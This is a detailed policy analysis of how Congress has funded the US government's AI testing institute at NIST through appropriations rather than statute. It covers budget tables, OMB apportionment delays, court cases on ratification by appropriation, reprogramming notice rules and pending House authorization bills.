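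Nobody in Congress seems to have argued publicly that $10 million is the right budget for the institute. Appropriators have mostly given reasons that apply to the CJS bill as a whole. In its statement on the FY2027 bill, the Senate committee cited "limited resources" and described balancing law enforcement, national security, economic development, science and space exploration. It also had to find extra money for the 2030 census, which the Constitution requires, and it told agencies to save on travel, rent and office supplies.

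General spending restraint is a poor explanation for a budget line this small. The $16 million increase that the administration requested for the institute is about 0.02% of the Senate committee's $81.1 billion bill. Congress was also considering much larger requests. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, the administration raised its request for air traffic control from $30.1 billion to $50.1 billion between 12 and 17 November 2026. That increase is more than 1,200 times the one requested for the institute.

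The case for restraint is stronger within NIST's own budget. Appropriators first decide roughly how much the laboratories will get, and $16 million is about 2 percent of that total and more than the president proposed to cut from fire and disaster research. The House Appropriations Committee was cutting NIST's total funding by 29.6 percent in the same bill, and many of the agency's programmes had older claims to the money than the institute did.

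Of the three fiscal years since FY2024, only FY2026 has a finished bill in which negotiators agreed on a sum for the institute. Congress funded FY2025 with a full-year stopgap and has so far funded FY2027 with a short one, without choosing a figure for the institute in either.

That year, President Trump proposed cutting the agencies in the CJS bill by an average of 18 percent, according to Federal Budget IQ, and the science agencies by more. Negotiators spent much of their effort restoring money that the White House wanted to cut. The administration had not asked for a larger institute, and flat funding was a reasonable result for an office with no statute and few defenders on the appropriations committees.

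Appropriators could also reasonably have asked why NIST needed more money when it had left a quarter of its FY2025 AI funding uncommitted that year. The late budget explains at least some of the gap, because NIST did not know its full-year funding until March 2025. The institute may have spent its own share in full.

Even the institute's supporters have been unsure how much it needs. In June 2026, Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the sum in his bill to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the institute would need. That uncertainty is a good reason for Congress not to commit to $100 million, but a much weaker reason to refuse $27 million, because NIST had by then published an estimate detailed enough to include the number of scientists and the cost of their equipment.

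## Proposed cuts to NIST and how Congress responded

The institute's $10 million is a small part of NIST's budget, which the White House has tried to cut by more than a quarter two years in a row. The institute relies on the rest of NIST for support staff and for expertise in fields such as cybersecurity, so a deep cut elsewhere in the agency could hurt it even if its own funding stayed the same.

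### FY2026: a proposed cut of $325 million

For FY2026, the Trump administration asked Congress for $831.9 million for NIST, which was $325 million, or 28 percent, less than the agency had in FY2025. Two changes account for the whole cut. The administration wanted to end the $175 million network of centres that advise smaller manufacturers, called the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, and to take $150 million from NIST's own research. It left construction money and the Manufacturing USA institutes alone. (Some accounts put the research cut at $100 million or $125 million, but the table that Gates and Szakal presented in March 2026 shows $150.0 million.)

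The administration justified the cut by saying that NIST had funded awards for "curricula that advance a radical climate agenda", MeriTalk reported. But NIST can't have spent anywhere near $325 million, the size of the proposed cut, on climate curricula. More than half of that money was for advice to manufacturers, and the research cuts included cybersecurity, privacy and the resilience of physical infrastructure.

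The administration wanted to maintain AI research. If that meant holding it at the FY2025 level of $51.0 million, the institute would have kept its funding, but the rest of NIST's research would have had to absorb the full $150 million cut, a reduction of almost 19 percent.

In July 2025, the House subcommittee that writes the Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill proposed $1.28 billion for NIST. MeriTalk said the bill rejected the president's cuts and raised the agency's budget by nearly $123 million, but this was wrong for the laboratories. The bill had $980 million for the research account, nearly $88 million for construction and nearly $273 million for community projects. With $212 million for the industry programmes, as in FY2025, these sums add up to $1.28 billion only if the $980 million includes the community projects, which would leave about $707 million for the rest of the research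 account.

That leaves about $707 million for NIST's own research, the amount the president had requested. The subcommittee had saved the manufacturing centres, added projects for its colleagues' districts and accepted the research cut in full. Its chairman, Hal Rogers of Kentucky, said Congress was "right-sizing" federal agencies.

The Senate Appropriations Committee approved its own bill on 17 July by 19 votes to 10. The bill proposed $1.6 billion for NIST, $447 million more than in FY2025, with about $1 billion of that in the research account, according to *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill* (Friedman, 2025). It also included $128 million for NIST's own buildings and $212 million for the industry programmes, bringing the sum of these items to about $1.34 billion. The remaining $260 million or so was probably for outside construction projects, which received $257.9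 million in the final act.

### What the FY2026 act gave NIST

President Trump signed the final act, Public Law 119-74, on 23 January 2026, after both chambers had passed it by wide margins. It provides $1,847.1 million for NIST. The table splits this amount and the other years' figures into the agency's own work, its industry programmes and community projects. The FY2027 columns come from the slides that Gates and Szakal presented in June.

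| Millions of dollars | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 request | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | FY2027 House committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's own research | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| NIST's own construction and repairs | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Industry programmes | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| **Total without community projects** | **1,157.0** | **831.9** | **1,183.9** | **854.0** | **1,025.2** |
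| Community projects | 0 | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| **Headline total** | **1,157.0** | **831.9** | **1,847.1** | **854.0** | **1,299.8** |

(Some columns differ from their totals by $0.1 million because of rounding.)

NIST's total funding grew by $690.2 million from FY2025 to FY2026, and community projects accounted for $663.2 million of the increase. About 4% of the increase went to NIST's own work. Funding for construction and repairs rose by $40.2 million, research funding fell by $13.3 million, and funding for the industry programmes stayed flat.

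Measuring from FY2025 also exaggerates the rise, because Congress left community projects out of that year's full-year stopgap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). Excluding those projects, NIST's budget was the same in FY2024 and FY2025. The headline increase is 60 percent when measured from FY2025 and 27 percent when measured from FY2024.

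Accounts of the same act differ widely depending on what they count. *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* (Zhang 2026) reported a slight increase for NIST, which matches the 2 percent rise when community projects are excluded. AIP's *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026) also excludes those projects from its figures.

In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, Democrats presented the full $1.25 billion as money for advances in fields such as AI, quantum science and carbon dioxide removal. Almost a third of it was for community projects, and NIST's own research funding had fallen. Their claim that Congress had rejected the president's $150 million research cut was better supported, because the final act restored $136.7 million of it.

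Community projects can also cost NIST money. NIST budget officials told the agency's outside advisers on 27 March 2026 that the $1.8 billion total was "overinflated", according to NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes* (2026). They said NIST may use 1 percent of the construction projects' money, or about $2.6 million, for overhead, but nothing from the $405.3 million for projects in the research account, so its staff must manage those grants without extra money. One percent of the research projects would be $4.1 million, or two-fifths of what the institute gets in a year.

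The officials planned to cover the $13.3 million research cut without layoffs by leaving some posts empty, hiring more slowly outside priority areas, and reducing grants and contracts. AI belongs to one of the fields that Gates and Szakal said NIST would protect, so the institute was probably among the last parts of NIST to be directly affected.

### FY2027: a much larger headline, almost the same cut

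In April 2026, the administration proposed $853.9 million for NIST for FY2027, $993.2 million (54 percent) less than in FY2026. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) quotes the same complaint about climate curricula as the year before, now under the heading "wasteful spending".

The new figure is three times the previous year's $325 million, but two-thirds of it is the $663.2 million for community projects, which the administration did not propose to renew. Members of Congress, not NIST, had chosen those projects. The projects include a cancer centre at the University of Kansas and a research building at the University of Kentucky, according to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships.

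Excluding community projects, the proposed cut was $329.9 million, or 28 percent, the same share as in the FY2026 request. The administration again wanted to close the manufacturing centres, and it would have cut $114.7 million from research and $40.2 million from construction. This was in effect the same request that Congress had turned down three months earlier, although the headline figure, which included community projects, made the change look larger.

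The administration gave a separate reason for defunding the manufacturing centres, saying they had failed to make American manufacturers more competitive globally. Under the request, NIST would have used leftover FY2026 money to wind the programme down and would have lost 89 positions. The centres would have had to support themselves. Arvind Raman, the administration's nominee to run NIST, had told a Senate committee in March that he supported the programme, and the Senate confirmed him in May.

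The White House said it was maintaining AI and quantum research "at key agencies", but the House Science Committee showed NIST's quantum programme falling by $28.0 million to $62.0 million. It also showed biotechnology falling by $19.0 million to $38.0 million. Only the AI budget would have grown, mostly to expand the institute.

The FY2027 request for NIST research is $22.0 million higher than the FY2026 request. It includes $73.0 million for AI, up from the $51.0 million NIST had in FY2025. If the administration meant to hold AI at the FY2025 level in its FY2026 request, the entire increase is for AI. In that case, the administration proposed a larger institute while requesting the same $656.2 million for all of NIST's other research.

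The administration wanted to cut NIST's work in cybersecurity and biotechnology while giving the institute more testing to do. This plan is awkward because the institute tests AI systems for cyber and biological threats, and NIST's specialists in those fields are obvious people for it to consult. The institute could use some of its new money to hire its own specialists, but it would then be paying to replace knowledge that NIST already had.

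NIST's FY2027 request replaced the research account's previous categories (laboratory programmes, corporate services, and standards coordination and special programmes) with seven budget programmes organized by subject. Comparing parts of the account with earlier years therefore requires care, because a change of category can look like a cut. NIST published a table that matches the old categories to the new ones.

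### The House and Senate figures for FY2027

The House Appropriations Committee approved its FY2027 bill by 32 votes to 28. Following the House pattern of the year before, it kept NIST's manufacturing centres at $175 million, accepted the president's figure for construction and gave NIST's own research slightly less than he requested. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, from the committee's Democrats, gives the research figure as $725 million "outside of community projects".

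The House bill has $1 billion for the research account, but $274.6 million of that is for community projects. Without those projects, the House proposed spending slightly less on research than the president's $729.2 million. Comparing the full $1 billion with the president's figure would wrongly suggest an increase of more than a third. The House total of $1,299.8 million is 30 percent below FY2026, but only 13 percent below if community projects are excluded from both years.

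The Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft on 12 November 2026. The committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST in a sentence about keeping the country ahead in quantum science, AI and advanced manufacturing. The summary does not break down the figure or show whether it includes community projects, so it can't be compared directly with the House's $1.3 billion.

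If the $1.1 billion excludes community projects, the comparable figures are $1,025.2 million in the House bill and $1,183.9 million in FY2026, so the Senate would give NIST about $75 million more than the House and about $84 million less than it has now. If the $1.1 billion includes them, NIST's own share is smaller. It would be about $825 million if the Senate provided as much for projects as the House did, which is less than the president requested.

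The first reading is more plausible. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reported that the Senate committee, unlike the House, wanted modest increases for the National Science Foundation and NASA's science programmes. A committee that favoured those increases is unlikely to have given NIST less than the president requested. Even on that reading, NIST's funding would fall, because a figure that rounds to $1.1 billion is below $1.15 billion, at least $34 million less than NIST had in FY2026 excluding community projects.

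The effect on research would depend on how much went to the other accounts. If the senators kept $212 million for the industry programmes and $128 million for construction, about $760 million of the $1.1 billion would remain for research, 10 percent less than in FY2026. If they held construction to $87.8 million, about $800 million would remain. Either amount would leave more for the research programmes funded alongside the institute than the House bill would.

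The FY2026 negotiations give some reason to expect a final figure above the House's. That year, the House subcommittee proposed about $707 million for NIST's research, and the final act provided $843.9 million. But one year is weak evidence, and the Senate seems to be starting from a lower total this time.

If Congress passed another full-year stopgap and dropped community projects from it, as it did in FY2025, NIST's total funding would fall by 36 percent, but the agency would not lose any money for its own work.

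### Money that arrived in instalments

After the president signed the act, NIST still needed approval of its spending plan before it could spend its full FY2026 budget. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also had to release the money through an apportionment. An agency may not commit more than OMB has released, even if Congress has provided more.

For eleven weeks, OMB released NIST's new money in short instalments. On 21 February, OMB (2026) gave all three NIST accounts 15 more days of funding. On 6 March, it gave the research and construction accounts another 15 days, and on 20 March it extended both to 10 April. The February letter also covered the Census Bureau's main programme account and several accounts at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

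On 27 March, NIST officials told the advisers that they were still waiting for the executive branch to approve the spending plan. On 10 April, OMB released the research account's funding for the whole year, divided by quarter. This was 77 days after the president signed the act and more than halfway through the fiscal year.

The instalments do not seem to have left NIST short of cash. Of the $907.8 million that OMB made available for the account's general use, it assigned $513.4 million, or 57 percent, to the two quarters that had already ended. The instalments more likely made planning harder. An office that is sure of its funding for only the next 15 days can pay salaries, but it can't easily sign a long contract or promise a university a grant.

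OMB can also attach conditions to money when it releases it. OpenOMB's *Research and Related Activities* shows that OMB barred the National Science Foundation from using certain funds in one account until ten business days after the agency gave OMB a detailed spending plan. OMB's April release of NIST's money had no such condition. Its only footnote allows NIST to use up to 1 percent of the account's appropriations to pay old bills that were originally charged to funds since cancelled.

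The release also makes it doubtful that a stalled spending plan was still blocking NIST's money in June. The June slides listed the plan as under review, but so did the March slides, and NIST may not have updated the label. OMB may have approved the plan at about the time it released the money, though no published document seems to confirm that.

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 requires the president to notify Congress when he wants to cancel or hold back money that it has provided. Slow reviews and short instalments of funding are harder to challenge because an administration can present them as ordinary paperwork. Senators are trying to tighten the rules in their FY2027 drafts, which add reporting and notification requirements, including some on spending plans, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation. Congress would learn sooner that money was late, but the requirements alone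 would not make OMB release it.

There is no public evidence that the FY2026 delay reduced the institute's budget or stopped any of its tests. Andrew Kane, the institute's chief of staff, and other officials presented NIST's AI work at the March meeting. The minutes list agreements with developers and joint testing with security agencies, with no mention of a funding shortage.

At $10 million a year, 15 days of funding comes to about $410,000 for the institute. NIST could have given it more than its share, because each instalment covered the whole research account. The institute may also have had older money to spend. The April release lists $5.2 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, probably the unspent part of the $10 million award the institute won in 2024.

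Any funds the institute could not commit by 30 September 2026 carried over within NIST's research account, so the delay probably held up its work more than it reduced its funding.

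## How spending bills stood in for a statute

Congress has paid for the institute since March 2024 without passing a law to create it. This is legal, and many federal offices start this way, because the head of a department can usually divide up its work without asking Congress. But funding does less for an office than a statute would. A spending bill can permit officials to pay for the office, show that Congress recognizes their work, and constrain them. NIST clearly has permission to pay for the institute, but Congress has given its work little recognition, and most of the constraints are political.

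### Permission to spend

An agency may use an appropriation only for the purposes for which Congress made it. The rule dates from 1809 and is now in section 1301 of title 31 of the US Code. Congress can't list every purchase in advance, so the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch on Congress's behalf, uses a test to decide what counts as a "necessary expense". The spending must help to carry out either the specific purpose of the appropriation or a function that the agency has legal authority to perform. No law may forbid it, and no other appropriation may already provide for it. GAO takes "necessary" to mean roughly "useful for the purpose" and leaves agencies a good deal of discretion.

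U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–74* (2026), the FY2026 spending act, provides NIST's research account for the agency's "necessary expenses". It defines the construction account more narrowly, limiting it to buildings and tying it to three sections of NIST's governing law. NIST couldn't pay for an AI test with construction money, but it could use research money as long as the test served a lawful function.

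NIST has several such functions. Its governing law directs it to develop measurements, test methods and standards. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added work on AI, including standards for trustworthy systems and a voluntary framework for managing risk. Neither law mentions the institute, but GAO's test concerns what the money is for, so it doesn't matter which office spends it. NIST seems to have taken the same view from the start. In 2024, Szakal presented the launch as a reprogramming of research money the agency already had.

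No law forbids the institute's work either. It is harder to say whether another appropriation already covers part of it. The institute's tasks have included resisting foreign regulation of American technology since the Department of Commerce remade it in June 2025. The FY2026 act already funds two other agencies to deal with foreign trade barriers, with $582 million for the International Trade Administration and $65 million for the US Trade Representative. An institute scientist who explains a test method to a foreign regulator is doing ordinary NIST work. If the same scientist spent a year bargaining over another country's AI law, GAO could reasonably ask why NIST was paying. It could ask a similar question about institute staff who, according to a November 2026 ABC News story, now report to the White House.

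The permission covers spending and nothing else, so it gives NIST no power to demand a model from a company.

### Recognition by Congress

If NIST demanded a model, government lawyers might argue that Congress had approved such demands by funding the institute year after year. Courts accept this argument, known as ratification by appropriation, only under strict conditions.

The Supreme Court set those terms in a wartime case, *Ex parte Endo* (1944). The War Relocation Authority was holding Mitsuye Endo, a US citizen of Japanese descent, in a camp, although the government conceded that she was loyal. The government argued that Congress had ratified such detention by funding the Authority. The Court disagreed, holding that to ratify an executive action, an appropriation must "plainly show a purpose to bestow the precise authority which is claimed". Congress had voted a lump sum for the Authority's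 whole programme and had earmarked nothing for holding loyal citizens.

The Court also declined to treat funding as authorization in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, lost his job after the government withdrew his security clearance on the word of informants he could not question. Congress had funded parts of the clearance programme, but the Court required explicit authorization because the procedure was constitutionally doubtful. It hinted that implicit approval might be enough in less troubling cases.

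Courts sometimes treat appropriations as congressional approval of an executive action. In *Brooks v. Dewar* (1941), ranchers challenged the flat fees that the interior secretary charged for grazing on public land. The Court sided with the secretary, partly because Congress had known about the fees and had repeatedly appropriated the proceeds. Lower courts have found this doctrine hard to apply. In 1984, two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether Congress, by funding the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, had ratified President Carter's decision to have it enforce laws on age discrimination and equal pay. Congress settled the matter that October by ratifying the change in a statute.

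None of this matters much for the institute's ordinary work. Voluntary testing raises no constitutional doubt, and NIST had the authority to do it before the institute existed, so Congress doesn't need to ratify it.

A court that applied the *Endo* standard would almost certainly reject a claim that this funding gave the office power to compel testing. Unlike in Endo's case, Congress has set aside money for this particular office, for both FY2024 and FY2026. But it did so in explanatory statements, which neither chamber enacted as law, and it gave the purpose as research, standards and testing, without suggesting that testing would be compulsory.

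The Supreme Court has been reluctant to rely on this kind of evidence in other cases too. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), it stopped work on the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect an endangered fish, even though the appropriations committees had written in their reports that they wanted it completed. The Court held that such statements "cannot be equated with statutes enacted by Congress". The next year Congress exempted the dam in the text of a spending act, and the Tennessee Valley Authority finished it.

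Congress can therefore use a spending act to authorize something if the act's text says so. In section 519 of the FY2026 act, for example, Congress deemed that year's intelligence money "specifically authorized" until a separate intelligence law passed. It wrote nothing comparable for the institute.

### Why directions in the statement do not bind

The institute's line is weak both as a constraint and as recognition because Congress left it out of the act.

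The leading case, *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), concerns a programme in a similar legal position. The Indian Health Service ran clinics for disabled Native American children in the Southwest. It paid for them from a lump-sum appropriation and kept Congress informed, but no statute mentioned them. In 1985 the Service ended the programme to build a national one, and children who had used it sued. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that courts could not review the decision, because when Congress appropriates a lump sum without restricting its use in the statute, the agency decides how to divide it.

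The Court drew on a 1975 GAO decision about a new fighter aircraft for the Navy. Congressional negotiators had written in their conference report that the Navy must adapt the plane the Air Force had chosen. The Navy picked a different one, and a losing manufacturer protested. GAO rejected the protest because the negotiators' condition was not in the act.

That decision also shows that section 4 of the FY2026 act adds little legal force. Like its FY2024 predecessor, section 4 gives the explanatory statement the same effect as a conference committee's statement, and the Navy had lawfully ignored a direction in a conference report.

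Congress can make figures in the statement binding by referring to them in the act, and for FY2026 it did this for several of NIST's sister agencies in the Commerce Department. It tied the Economic Development Administration's $400 million in assistance to a table in the statement, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would do the same in its FY2027 draft. For FY2026, Congress also tied all $4,968.0 million in the main operating account of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to such tables.

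In NIST's research account, Congress did this only for the $405.3 million in community projects. NIST must give each of those outside projects the exact sum in the table, but it does not have to do the same for its own institute.

Agencies usually follow the statement anyway, because they have to ask the same committees for money every year. The Court noted in *Lincoln* that an agency that ignores what Congress expects may face "grave political consequences". For example, appropriators can put an ignored instruction into the next act, which makes it binding. The FY2026 negotiators wrote that the statement "indicates congressional intent" and that directions in the House and Senate reports "should be complied with", according to excerpts in the National Academies' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026).

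An administration willing to fight Congress can still refuse to follow committee instructions. In 2008, President George W. Bush ordered agencies not to base spending decisions on earmarks that appeared only in committee documents.

### Ceilings, floors and riders

The wording of a limit determines whether an agency may spend more or less than the stated sum, but whether the limit is law depends on where it appears.

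| Wording | FY2026 example | Location | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not to exceed" | $5,000 for NIST's official receptions | Act | NIST may spend less but not more |
| "Not less than" | $16.4 million to enforce duties on unfairly priced or subsidized Chinese goods | Act | The agency may spend more but not less |
| "Shall be for" | $175 million for NIST's manufacturing centres | Act | NIST must use the full sum for the centres |
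| "None of the funds" | Promoting tobacco exports | Act | The agencies may spend nothing on it |
| "No less than" | $55 million for all NIST work on AI | Statement | NIST is expected to reach the sum, but no law requires it |
| "Up to" | $10 million for the institute | Statement | NIST is expected to stay within the sum, but no law requires it |

NIST therefore has a legal limit on what it spends on receptions and no legal limit on what it spends on the institute.

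The tobacco ban is a rider, a condition that Congress attaches to a spending bill. Riders can be much broader. In the same act, Congress barred the Commission on Civil Rights from spending on any activity that one section of the commission's statute does not explicitly authorize. If Congress put a similar rider on NIST's research account, the agency would have to justify each of the institute's tasks from the text of a statute. It could do that for AI standards but would struggle to do it for resisting foreign regulation.

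Riders have legal force, but enforcement can be weak. In 2011, Congress barred the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral dealings with China. The office spent about $3,500 on talks with Chinese officials anyway, because the Justice Department considered the ban unconstitutional when applied to diplomacy. GAO, which has no power to impose penalties, concluded that the office had broken the law.

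### Notice before moving money

The FY2026 act does have one binding rule that applies to the institute. Section 505 requires 30 days' notice for reprogramming, and both the notice period and the thresholds match those in the House's FY2027 bill. Besides increases, the rule covers ending a programme, cutting one by 5 percent, or adding money to an activity for which funds "have been denied or restricted". It also applies to unspent money from earlier years.

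Whether the thresholds apply to the institute depends on whether it counts as a separate programme. The Senate Appropriations Committee's FY2027 *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which covers a different bill, suggests that it would. For purposes of a 1985 budget law, the statement defines a programme as any item with a dollar amount in a spending act or its accompanying documents. If the same definition applies to the CJS bill, the institute's $10 million makes it a separate programme.

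The negotiators asked for more in the FY2026 statement than the act requires. According to Federal Budget IQ, they wrote that agencies may not cut or reprogram listed items "without prior approval of the Committees", and they wanted all such requests by July. The committees can't legally require approval, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't veto executive decisions without passing a new law. NIST must tell the committees what it plans to do and wait 30 days. It may then legally proceed even if the chairman objects, though few budget officers would lightly ignore an objection.

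Congress could demand notice of smaller changes without making the figures binding. In H.R. 8845, the House bill for FY2027, any departure from the committee report's figures for NOAA's activities would be subject to the notice requirement in section 505. The bill has no such clause for NIST's research account.

### What NIST could lawfully have spent in FY2026

In FY2026, one hypothetical NIST director might have wanted to give the institute $15 million, another $10 million and a third nothing.

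The director who chose $10 million would have had the easiest choice to defend, because the sum is within the research account, serves a lawful purpose, and matches the statement exactly.

Spending $15 million would also have been lawful. The research account had $843.9 million left after community projects, and nothing in the act limited the institute's share. But the extra $5 million is ten times the $500,000 threshold for notice, so NIST would have had to notify the committees by letter and wait. The committees might also have argued that the words "up to" restricted the institute's funds, in which case any increase would have required notice.

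Under section 505, money is not available for a reprogramming until the committees have received the required notice. An agency that skips the letter and spends the money anyway risks violating the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not made available. In 2014, GAO concluded that the Defense Department had violated the Antideficiency Act by spending money to move five detainees out of Guantánamo Bay without the 30 days' notice that a spending law required.

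NIST may even have been able to reach $15 million without exceeding the ceiling. The $5.2 million from the Technology Modernization Fund is separate from the $10 million in the statement, so the institute could probably have used both.

Spending nothing would also have been lawful. "Up to $10 million" includes zero, and the statement isn't binding. NIST could have closed the institute 30 days after giving the required notice that it was ending a programme. Anyone who sued to save it would probably have lost under *Lincoln*. NIST would still have had its AI duties under the 2020 act, but the Information Technology Laboratory could have carried them out.

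What NIST did with the unused $10 million would have mattered more. It could have spent the money on other research or carried it over. To meet the $55 million minimum for AI, it would have had to move about $9 million or $10 million into its other AI programmes, which had $45 million to $46 million that year. If the White House had withheld the money to stop NIST from spending it at all, the Impoundment Control Act would have required the president to notify Congress. That law protects the size of the research account, but not a $10 million line that appears only in the statement.

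### Changing the name

The renamings of 2025 and 2026 did not need a vote in Congress because no statute had named the institute. A 1950 reorganization plan also lets the commerce secretary assign most of the department's functions to any of its offices. In slides on the first renaming, NIST (2025) attributed the decision to Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting "under the direction of President Trump".

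By contrast, a statute sets the official name of the Department of Defense. When President Trump wanted to call it the Department of War in September 2025, he could order only a secondary title. The text that the House Science Committee (2026) considered in June would set the institute's name by statute too. Under that text, the commerce secretary "shall establish" a centre in NIST, "to be known as" the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A later secretary who wanted a different name would have to ask Congress to change it.

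The reprogramming rules required Commerce to notify the appropriations committees by letter of each renaming. A similar rule was in force for the first one because the FY2025 stopgap generally carried forward the conditions of the FY2024 act. No notice of either change seems to be public, but Commerce may still have sent one, since such letters normally go straight to the committees.

Commerce kept the institute inside NIST in 2025, which made the change legally simpler. Section 512 of the FY2026 act bars agencies from transferring money to another part of the government unless a spending act authorizes it. If the president had wanted to move the whole institute to the Energy Department, for instance, he could not have transferred its budget without that authority.

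The new mission raised more of a policy question than the new name did, because Congress had provided the first $10 million for an AI Safety Institute. That purpose was no more legally binding than the funding ceiling. Congress used the new name in the FY2026 statement, seven months after the change, so appropriators had plainly noticed the change and decided not to object.

### If the line disappeared

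The effect of dropping the line would depend heavily on how Congress did it. If negotiators simply left the institute out of the FY2027 statement, NIST could keep funding it from the research account, as it did in FY2025, and would no longer be bound by the $10 million ceiling. But the institute would lose political protection, because a NIST director could spend the money on something else without seeming to defy anyone.

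The institute can keep its funding when a regular spending act doesn't mention it, though a clause in stopgap laws might suggest otherwise. Under the November 2025 resolution, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), stopgap money for an activity ended once Congress passed the regular act "without any provision for such project or activity". Congress has never mentioned the institute in the text of a CJS act. When the FY2026 act ended that stopgap, the institute continued with money from the regular research account.

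Negotiators could go further and write in the statement that they were providing no money for the institute. NIST could still legally fund it, but the agency would have to be ready for a dispute and would first need to notify the committees, because Congress would have "denied" the funds.

Only a rider in the act could force the institute to close, and one sentence barring NIST from using any of its funds for the institute would be enough. The effects could outlast the year. According to the bill-tracking site Legilist, the November 2025 stopgap generally barred agencies from starting or resuming activities that had gone unfunded the year before. If a later stopgap included a similar clause, NIST would have to wait for a regular appropriation before reopening the institute.

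A statute would not fully protect the institute from losing its funding. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, its own advisory body on science, by law in 1972 but stopped funding it in 1995, and the office closed that September. Congress never repealed the law, so the office still exists in statute but has no staff or budget.

### Acceptance or executive control

Supporters of the institute can fairly argue that Congress has accepted it. Negotiators included it in the FY2024 statement under a Democratic president and in the FY2026 statement under a Republican one. The FY2026 act passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. When Commerce renamed the institute in 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the survival of its core mission "reflects bipartisan support from lawmakers, industry groups, and the public". *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026),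 which supporters sent to House appropriators that April, described the $10 million as "allocated to" the institute, which sounds firmer than "up to".

The votes are weaker evidence of support for the institute than the repeated lines in the statements. Members were voting on three spending bills at once, covering everything from the FBI to the national parks, and many may never have heard of the institute. The Court made much the same point in *Endo*, that Congress can support a large programme without endorsing every part of it. But somebody had to decide to write the lines in the statements, and they show that a small group of appropriators from both parties wanted the institute to exist, or at least did not mind it.

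The spending bills did not decide what the institute should do. Commerce rewrote its mission in 2025 without a vote. Neither the lack of a permanent leader nor the halt in publishing broke any condition in the FY2026 act. If appropriators dislike how the administration runs the institute, their easiest penalty is to cut its budget, which would hurt the institute's testing more than it would hurt the officials responsible.

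Although the acceptance argument is right about the politics, the law supports the argument for executive control. The law matters more when the two sides disagree, because acceptance helps the institute only while the administration wants to keep it. The members who advanced the House Science Committee's bill to put the institute into law evidently thought yearly funding was not enough.

In the text of the next CJS act, appropriators could set a minimum for NIST to spend on the institute and require it to publish its test results. These provisions would take a few lines, and Congress would usually have to include them again every year. House rules discourage this by letting any member object to a spending bill that changes existing law or funds something no law has authorized. The House often waives those objections, however.

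## Bills that would authorize a yearly sum

Members of Congress have been trying to establish the institute in law since 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to do so in July of that year. In September, the House Science Committee approved its own version, which would have created a permanent AI centre at NIST and was one of nine bills listed in the committee's *Science Committee Passes Nine Bills to Support the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*. Neither bill got a vote in the full House or Senate, and both expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, so neither authorized any funding.

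Three House proposals from 2026 would each authorize a different amount.

| Proposal | Authorized sum | Total | Law expires | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu bill (H.R. 8516) | $10 million for FY2027 only | $10 million | 6 years after enactment | Introduced |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | $100 million a year, FY2027 to FY2029 | $300 million | 3 years after enactment | Discussion draft |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | $20 million a year, FY2027 to FY2032 | $120 million | 5 years after enactment | House Science Committee approved it 29–0 |

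The *American Leadership in AI Act*, proposed by California Democrat Ted Lieu, would authorize the smallest sum, $10 million (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). That amount matches the institute's current ceiling, and the bill would authorize it for one of the six years the centre would exist.

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed ten times as much in their draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They released it on 4 June to gather comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

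The draft's $100 million would have to pay for much more than the institute does now. The draft gives the centre 27 lettered duties, including running a new audit system. The centre would license private auditors, read their reports on AI developers and refer possible violations to the attorney general. The money would also cover the centre's work on the safety reports that developers would have to file.

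### Fees that skip the appropriators

The draft is also the only one of the three proposals that would itself provide money. The centre's director could charge fees to the licensed auditors and to AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account, which the director could spend "without further appropriation", so the clause is itself an appropriation. The Supreme Court accepted a comparable arrangement in 2024 for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its budget from the Federal Reserve instead of a yearly spending bill.

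The fees could not exceed the centre's costs. Those costs include all its work under the draft, not just the audits, so developers could pay for the whole centre. But the director would first have to set the fees through a formal rulemaking, which would delay them, and the law would expire after three years.

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes its audits and transparency reports for developers. The House sent the bill to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action after that.

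### The committee vote of 25 June

H.R. 9363 has advanced furthest of these bills. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later with no votes against. The committee considered the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

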